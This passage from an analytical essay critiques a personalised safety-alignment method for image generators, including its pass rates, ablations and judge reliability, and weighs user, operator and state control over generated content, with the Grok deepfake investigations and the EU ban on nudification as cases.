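L1 produces better-looking images than SafetyDPO, but it also beats the unmodified generator, which has had no safety training that a profile could relax. A simpler explanation is that PSA was trained on images from FLUX.1-dev, a better generator. In Lei and colleagues' own comparison, FLUX.1-dev had an aesthetic score of 6.45, against 5.91 for SDXL and 4.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training on its images could improve quality whatever the user's profile.

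Researchers could test whether the gain in quality comes from relaxed constraints by training a second adapter on the same images with the profiles shuffled among the users. Any gain that remained could not come from relaxed constraints. The same adapter would also show how much of the fall in IP comes from training on Sage itself, rather than from matching profiles to users.

Captions of everyday photographs also contain hardly anything to censor, so they cannot be used to test whether a permissive user gets allowed content back. They are more useful for measuring side effects. Under L5, the strictest profile, SDXL's CLIPScore was lower than with any other method tested on that model, including SafetyDPO and two methods that erase concepts from the generator. Lei and colleagues call the score "relatively stable", but a family using this profile would get ordinary pictures that match their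 captions less well than before.

### Which part of the profile does the work

Lei and colleagues trained versions of PSA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only the personal attributes or only the category lists from a profile, to see what each contributes. The last column gives the share of images that the vision-language classifier flagged.

| Version | Pass rate | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 22.1% | 78.5% |
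| Attributes only | 38.4% | 51.2% |
| Category lists only | 51.2% | 29.4% |
| Both | 64.3% | 26.6% |

The lists helped much more than the attributes, which fits the evidence that demographics predict individual ratings poorly. This is also good for users who would rather state their limits than disclose their age and religion. But with the lists alone, PSA passed less often than the unmodified generator did with rewritten prompts (54.6%). On these results, a company that wanted to avoid demographic profiles would do slightly better by rewriting prompts than by training this adapter.

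Adding the attributes raised the pass rate by 13 points while reducing flagged images by less than 3. The gain is puzzling because, in training, the right image for a harmful prompt depends only on whether the user bans the concept. A generator that receives the user's lists should therefore learn little from also knowing that the user is 60 and Christian.

Lei and colleagues suggest that the generator uses the attributes to determine how strongly to apply each ban. That is possible, since a list of broad categories doesn't specify this. The gain could also come from the scoring, because the judge that decides whether an image passes is also given the user's attributes. In an early version of the paper, the judge's instructions included checking whether the image matched the user's age, religion and gender. An image that fit the judge's associations with a 60-year-old Christian might then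 pass more easily. Scoring the same images with a judge given only the lists would settle the question.

### Harmful concepts missing from the training data

Lei and colleagues also tested PSA on 21 concepts held out of its training, three from each of the seven subjective categories. The concepts include a burning cross, an execution by guillotine and rope bondage. The test used SDXL with the L5 profile, which should have blocked all of them. The figures give the share of images that the vision-language classifier flagged.

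| Generator | Concepts in the training data | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SDXL | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| SafetyDPO | 48.5% | 62.1% |
| PSA, L5 | 12.4% | 35.2% |

PSA still did better than SafetyDPO, but its share of flagged images nearly tripled. L5 represents a five-year-old girl, and more than a third of the images made for her from these prompts contained harmful content. Because the test used no other profile, it doesn't show whether PSA filters new concepts differently for different users, and it might also remove them for a permissive user.

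The new concepts all belong to categories PSA had trained on, and whole new categories would probably be harder. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, examined this problem in text encoders, the part of a generator that turns a prompt into numbers. They wrote 30 harmful terms for each of seven categories and looked for a small set of directions in the encoder's output that captures them. Then they left out one category at a time, found the directions from the other six, and compared how well those directions covered the category left out:

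$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{coverage of the category left out}}{\text{coverage of the six categories used}}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that a safeguard built on six kinds of harm also covers the seventh. The ratios were far lower, and using more directions did not bring them near 1. Different kinds of harm had about as little in common as unrelated harmless subjects.

Covering more harmful content also affected harmless content. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful terms from ordinary ones, and it caught 94.5% of the harmful terms it had not seen. But it also flagged 27.0% of acceptable terms about subjects such as medical emergencies, historical conflict and combat sports, compared with 3.4% of other harmless terms. The analysis covers text encoders, not PSA's adapter, but it gives reason to expect that a generator made stricter in general will miss unfamiliar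 harms and also remove content that the historian and the medical educator need.

### What the pass rate leaves out

GPT-4.1-mini, which had guessed the simulated users' preferences, also judged whether the images respected them. Lei and colleagues checked this judge against three human experts on 120 cases. In 84.2% of cases, it agreed with the experts' majority verdict on whether an image passed. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.72. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 84.2% agreement with only two possible verdicts allows a kappa of about 0.69 at most. Either way, the agreement is fairly good. But the experts applied the same invented lists as the judge, so the check shows that GPT-4.1-mini can apply a list but doesn't test whether the list is right.

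When they disagreed, the judge tended to be stricter and to flag ambiguous images. Lei and colleagues consider this desirable for a safety evaluation. In a comparison of personalised systems, this strictness is a bias because it favours whichever system removes more.

The pass rate also merges over-suppression and under-suppression into one number, and the paper does not report the two failures separately. The pass rates can, however, be set beside the share of images in which the vision-language classifier found nothing harmful:

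| Method | SD 1.5, nothing flagged | SD 1.5, pass rate | SDXL, nothing flagged | SDXL, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 21.5% | 22.1% | 15.8% | 19.3% |
| Unmodified + rewriting | 59.8% | 54.6% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| SafetyDPO + rewriting | 62.5% | 56.4% | 60.2% | 57.2% |
| PSA | 73.4% | 64.3% | 80.6% | 68.4% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns for both generators. That would be odd if many test cases involved users who allowed the content, because harmless pictures would fail those cases and lower the pass rate.

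The unmodified SDXL allows a rough estimate of how many such cases there were. It showed something harmful in 84.2% of images, whoever was asking. If a share $q$ of the cases involve a user who bans the content, and if the judge and the classifier see the same things in the images, the pass rate should be

$$0.842\,(1 - q) + 0.158\,q = 0.193$$

This gives a $q$ of about 0.95. If the judge also failed half of the allowed images for other reasons, $q$ would still be about 0.87. The estimate is crude, and Lei and colleagues could replace it by publishing the real proportion. But if it is roughly right, a generator that removed all harmful content for everyone, without reading any profiles, would pass about 90% of the time, compared with 68.4% for PSA.

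PSA's higher pass rate therefore cannot show that it follows profiles better than the alternatives, because the difference could equally come from removing more content.

### Replications and newer generators

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the PSA experiments or a test of the method on a newer generator. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which date from 2022 and 2023. These models process the prompt through separate cross-attention layers, where PSA attaches its adapter. FLUX.1 processes text and image together, so developers would have to attach the adapter elsewhere, and the results might differ.

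Research on uniform safety methods gives some reason for caution. Azam and colleagues found that traditional concept-erasure methods can backfire on modern architectures. But Park and colleagues report that their safeguard, CALM, reduced unsafe images on SDXL and on three more recent generators, FLUX.1, SANA1.5 and OmniGen2.

CALM doesn't use profiles, but it has a part that could. It stores pairs of matching harmful and harmless phrases, sorted by category. For each pair, it checks which of the two phrases the prompt resembles more:

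$$m_i = \cos(x, u_i) - \cos(x, b_i)$$

Here $x$, $u_i$ and $b_i$ are the text encoder's vectors for the prompt, the harmful phrase and the harmless phrase. CALM combines these margins into a score for each category, picks the few categories with the strongest evidence of harm, and edits only the words that fall on the harmful side. If there is no such evidence, it leaves the picture unchanged. A developer could personalise CALM without training a generator by limiting it to the categories a user bans, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

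Other researchers still rely on invented users. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) presents a benchmark of personalised safety for vision-language models that combines real images with generated questions and generated user backgrounds. The paper explains that public data rarely contain an image, a question and the asker's background together. DIVE has real raters and real images, but nobody seems to have published a generator trained on it.

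### A swap test with real raters

The missing experiment is a profile-swap test judged by real people. Each participant would list what they ban and allow. The generator would then use the same prompts and seeds to make images for the participant's own profile, for other participants' profiles and for no profile. Participants would rate the images without knowing which profile, if any, was used for each.

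Let $S_{ij}$ be the share of images made for person $j$ that person $i$ finds acceptable, and $S_{i0}$ the share that person $i$ accepts from the unmodified generator. Averaged over the participants,

$$\text{general effect} = \overline{S_{ij}} - \overline{S_{i0}} \qquad \text{steering} = \overline{S_{ii}} - \overline{S_{ij}} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

Suppose people accept 70% of the images made for them, 55% of those made for someone else and 20% of the unmodified ones. The method raises acceptance by 50 points, but only 15 of those points come from steering toward each person's own preferences. Maerten and colleagues made this kind of comparison for aesthetic taste.

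Swapping profiles between two participants of the same age and religion who ban opposite things would show whether the generator uses the ban lists. Swapping profiles between two participants with the same bans but different backgrounds should produce much the same pictures, and if it doesn't, the generator is responding to their backgrounds. The researchers should also count separately how often banned content appears and how often allowed content is missing.

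The prompts would have to include cases near people's limits, such as a bruise, a boxing match or a surgical diagram. Existing collections contain few of these. *InGuard* (2026) reports that image-safety benchmarks record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how severe they are. It also reports that most benchmarks contain only risky prompts.

A first version of this test would need no new raters. Lei and colleagues already have images for the same prompts under L1 to L5, and they could have their judge score each image against all five profiles. This would show whether the profile matters, but not whether the profiles describe real people. Piao and colleagues did something similar for safety filters when they had people label the same pictures under five policies.

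For the version of the test with real people, Rastogi and colleagues have shown that recruiting a large and varied group is practical. At the rate they paid, having 200 participants rate about 50 images each would cost $4,500. The harder problem is ethical, because the most important participants are those with the strictest limits, and researchers would have to show them images they have asked not to see. Researchers could let participants read a short description of each image first and count a refusal to look as a rejection.

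## How far a user's preference should reach

Even if a generator followed every profile perfectly, its operator would still have to decide which preferences to honour. One user wants open wounds, another wants a cartoon that mocks an ethnic group, and a third wants a nude picture of a colleague. The argument for letting users decide goes like this:

1. People differ about which images are harmful.
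2. Any single standard therefore fails some of them.
3. The person who views an image bears the harm of viewing it.
4. So the viewer should choose what to see.

The last step also assumes the liberal idea that whoever would bear a harm should decide whether to risk it. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to restrict an adult's liberty.

### The best case for user control

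The medical educator's adult students expect to see accurate anatomy, so a refusal spoils the lesson and protects nobody.

A trauma survivor has an even stronger case. Suppose a woman who survived a house fire wants no flames in her pictures, not even candles on a birthday cake. No company would ban candles for everyone, and no violence classifier would flag them. Only she knows what upsets her, and following her preference takes nothing away from other people.

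The parent's case is slightly different because the parent chooses what the child sees. It fits the argument only if we add that a parent may decide for a child who is too young to decide.

The survivor and the parent want a stricter generator, which rarely affects anyone else. The educator wants a more permissive one, and the argument is harder to defend for requests like this.

### Where the premises are weak

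DIVE's ratings support the first premise, but disagreement about harm is a reason to defer to users only when it concerns their own reactions. A user is the best authority on whether wounds upset her. If she says that an ethnic caricature harms nobody, however, she is making a claim about other people and may be wrong.

The second premise is true, but personal standards fail people too. By Lei and colleagues' measure, nearly a third of PSA's images on SDXL didn't meet the preferences of the simulated user they were made for. A parent might reasonably prefer a uniform children's product that works to a personal filter that lets unwanted images through. A company could also offer a few standards, such as separate ones for children, general use and medicine. The premise is a good argument for having more than one standard, but it doesn't show that every user needs their own.

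The assumption behind the last step is weakest where people cannot judge a harm in advance. Nobody can fully judge a picture before seeing it, though a system can help. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues showed raters the prompt first, then let them choose whether to view the image. A harder case is someone in a suicidal crisis who asks for images of self-harm that they would have banned a month earlier. PSA leaves the limit on self-harm images to the user's profile. An operator could instead let users tighten this limit at once but make them wait a few days before loosening it.

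### Harm to people who never see the image

The most serious problem is with the third premise, because an image can harm people other than its viewer. A sexual deepfake, a realistic fake showing a real person naked or in a sexual act, harms the person it depicts. The requester's consent does not cover that person, who did not ask for the image and may never see it.

Demeaning stereotypes also harm people other than the user, but a caricature of an ethnic group depicts no particular person who could be asked for consent. One such picture seen by one user probably changes little. The harm comes from repetition, for instance when a generator draws a sexualised woman for millions of users who typed only "a secretary".

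A defender of user control could reply that operators should let adults generate what they like and leave publication to the law, because the harm comes from sharing. This argument is strong for gore and has some force for caricature, since a historian may need a propaganda poster for a lecture on racism. It is weak for deepfakes, because many people would feel violated by a fake nude of themselves even if only one person saw it, and the operator cannot stop the file from spreading once a user has downloaded it.

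Asking viewers to rate images cannot solve this problem. Even DIVE's question about harm to others covered only other viewers. A deepfake of a stranger may look like an ordinary nude to every rater, because nothing in the picture shows whether the person agreed to it.

### Sorting the hard cases

For each kind of image, it helps to ask who is affected if only the requester sees it and who is affected if the requester shares it.

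| Image | Affected if kept private | Also affected if shared | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude of an invented adult | The viewer | Unwilling viewers, children | The adult user |
| Nude of a real adult who consents | The viewer and the person depicted | The same, plus the person depicted if they agreed only to private use | The person depicted, then the user |
| An invented soldier's open wound | The viewer | Unwilling viewers | The user |
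| A religious figure whom some believers do not depict | The viewer | Believers who come across it | The user in private, platforms for publication |
| Ethnic caricature | Mostly the viewer | The group it demeans | The operator, with exceptions for teaching and history |

Believers might be harmed merely by knowing that someone has made a religious picture they object to. If that counts as harm, anyone could veto any image by objecting strongly enough, and users would have very little control. It seems more workable to count being shown an unwanted picture as a harm, but not the knowledge that it exists, though some believers would reject that distinction.

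Caricature is the least settled case. A private copy does little direct harm, which favours following the user's preference, but an operator that produces such pictures on request also supplies people who intend to publish them. A rule based on purpose would suit the historian, but the operator can't easily check a user's purpose.

### The safety floor and who sets it

A safety floor is the set of restrictions that no user's preference can switch off. Lei and colleagues recommend a "Universal Safety Floor" for products that use PSA, which would block content they call objectively harmful, such as child sexual abuse material. Users could personalise only the restrictions beyond this floor. The experiments did not test one.

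PSA excluded three of Sage's ten categories from personal control during training: illegal activity, infringement of intellectual property, and political content. It describes these as universal categories that need to be suppressed for everyone, and it leaves the other seven to the user's profile.

This division doesn't match the distinction between harm to the viewer and harm to others. Users may allow hate and harassment, which have targets, but not a political cartoon, which may harm nobody. A picture of a burglary shows an illegal activity, but a crime novelist could lawfully put it on a book cover. A sexual deepfake might count as sexuality, which the user controls, or as illegal activity. The most permissive test profile, L1, lists non-consensual content among its personal bans, although a working floor would block it for everybody.

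The researchers decided which categories were universal, and their split does not follow from how easily people recognise the content either. The experts who checked Sage agreed about equally well on all ten categories, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88. An operator that adopted the researchers' list would also adopt their judgement of what is universal.

A floor based on harm to others would be easier to defend. It would first protect children and real people who have not consented, and it would permit political content unless the operator could name how it harmed someone.

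Even a well-chosen floor needs reliable enforcement. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that finds unsafe regions early in generation and limits their influence on the rest of the picture. It erased unwanted concepts in 91% of cases when generating a picture from text, but in only 77% when editing an existing one. Editing is harder because the uploaded picture keeps feeding unsafe content into the new one through most of the denoising steps. Safeguards that look only for unsafe text also miss unsafe uploads, such as a nude picture submitted with a request for a necklace.

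An operator would therefore need several safeguards. At least one should check the finished image without access to the user's profile, because a check that uses the profile could learn to relax the minimum safety standard for permissive users.

### Grok's "spicy mode"

xAI's chatbot Grok, which also has an account on the social network X, shows what can happen when a permissive image product works on photographs of other people. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*, which relays a Reuters report, describes a "spicy mode" that generated explicit content featuring real women and minors. A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded: "This is not spicy. This is illegal."

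The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% contained people in "minimal attire". Of these images, 81% showed people who presented as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini estimated the ages, and minimal attire does not prove a lack of consent, so the figures do not measure how many images were abusive.

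Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had assessed the risks to people in the UK, prevented them from seeing illegal intimate images, removed such images quickly, and used effective age checks to keep children away from pornography. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block the site in the most serious cases. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

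An adult who switches on explicit content is choosing what to view, but when the same product can edit a stranger's photograph, that choice also affects the stranger. The permissive setting alone does not explain the Grok episode. Figueiredo (2026), in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*, reports that Ofcom officials described the investigation as centring on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's image-editing features.

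MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the investigation did not include xAI because the Online Safety Act limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images made by standalone chatbots. However, the Act treats AI-generated images that users share on a social network like any other user's post. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) adds that X has since introduced measures to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images.

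On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the case as open that day. Ofcom had not published a final decision, so the case does not yet establish that X broke the law.

### The European Union's ban

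The British investigation is mainly about how images spread on a platform. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, goes further and bans certain AI systems that make them. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added it, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* links the lawmakers' demand to the Grok controversy.

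The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to its generation or manipulation. It also covers child sexual abuse material. That part has no exception for consent, though it allows for lawful work such as criminal investigations and safety testing.

A company may not put a system intended to make such material on the EU market. The ban also covers a general-purpose generator if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A setting that let users switch those safeguards off would probably put a company in breach, since the regulation lists "user-facing functionalities" among the features that can make abuse foreseeable. Deployers, roughly those who use a system professionally, break the ban only if they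 use it in order to make such material.

The regulation requires the consent of the person depicted, whereas a profile that allows sexual content records only the viewer's. The regulation still leaves a good deal to user preference. Its ban on intimate material does not cover nudes of people who are not identifiable, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or medical uses to which the person depicted has consented. The medical educator's anatomical drawing therefore falls outside the ban, as do gore, religious imagery and ethnic caricature, although other laws may apply to them.

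### Objections to profiles

Even when a preference concerns only the user, the profile that records it can cause problems such as stereotyping. Among PSA's five test profiles, the two Christians with depression both ban self-harm and sexual content, and the only user with an intellectual disability is a small child with the strictest settings. A generator trained on such profiles might learn to apply a child's settings to an adult with the same disability.

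Lei and colleagues reply that real systems should rely on what users explicitly choose rather than infer preferences from demographics. That is the right principle, but in their results, leaving out the personal attributes lowered PSA's pass rate by 13 points. Developers who follow the advice would have to make up that difference another way, perhaps by asking users more detailed questions about content.

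Another objection is that people can lie. A 13-year-old can enter an age of 35, and anyone can claim to teach anatomy. Age needs a check that does not depend on the profile. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for not having age checks. Occupations are harder to verify, but the floor makes this matter less. If the floor blocks what would harm other people, an adult who falsely claims to be a doctor gets only pictures that any adult could reasonably ask for.

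Profiles that record religion or health also create a privacy risk. Turning them into an embedding does not make them anonymous, because the embedding is meant to preserve the same information. A list of banned subjects can also be revealing, since blocking pictures of miscarriage or self-harm may disclose part of a user's medical history. The European Union's regulation leaves data-protection law in force. It permits companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict conditions. Personalising a filter is a different purpose and would need its own legal basis. An operator can reduce the risk by asking what a user wants to avoid without asking why, and by storing the answer on the user's device, though the system still has to receive the list when it makes a picture.

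Finally, Lei and colleagues warn that personalisation could create "visual echo chambers", in which people see only images that suit them. They don't measure this risk, and the only remedy they describe is careful design of what users are exposed to. The risk seems smaller for pictures requested for private use than for a news feed, because the user already knows what he asked for. It would be greater if a publisher personalised the illustrations in a history lesson, so that some pupils saw a battle without casualties. Showing people what they have banned would be a bad remedy, especially for the trauma survivor. A short notice that the system has removed something would let them know the picture is incomplete without making them see the banned content.

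### User, parent, operator and state

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Knows their own reactions | Cannot consent for other people |
| Parent | Knows the child | May block things an older child needs |
| Operator | Controls the system and can see misuse | Answers mainly to its own business interests |
| State | Can bind every operator in its territory | Acts slowly and has little power beyond its borders |

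These powers can be combined. Let $S$, $O$, $P$ and $U$ be the sets of images that the state, the operator, the parent and the user permit. The system may then show

$$A = S \cap O \cap P \cap U$$

which means only the images that all four permit. For an adult, $P$ drops out. Under this rule anyone can make the system stricter, but nobody can restore what someone else has removed. The trauma survivor therefore gets what she wants by changing her own settings. The medical educator may not, because if the operator's set excludes anatomy, nothing she enters in her profile can bring it back.

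An operator that wants to respect a user's preference has to set its default separately from its limit. The default, like Oryx-IG's cultural default, applies to users who have stated no preference, and it can be cautious. The limit determines how far an adult can loosen the settings, and it should be more permissive than the default. Google lets the developer who builds an app set the thresholds, so the app's users can change them only if the developer gives them that control.

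A parent's authority should shrink as the child grows up. Blocking all nudity makes sense for a five-year-old, but the same setting could keep a 16-year-old from seeing a diagram about contraception. An operator could have certain parental restrictions expire at set ages unless the parent renews them.

The state has the strongest claim to set limits where an image harms someone other than the user or the user's child, because that person has no settings to change. But governments can put too much in the floor, such as a ban on political satire, which users could not opt out of. EU legislators had to justify their ban publicly as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression, and they confined its first part to realistic depictions of identifiable people. Operators that add political content to their own floors should have to give the same kind of justification.
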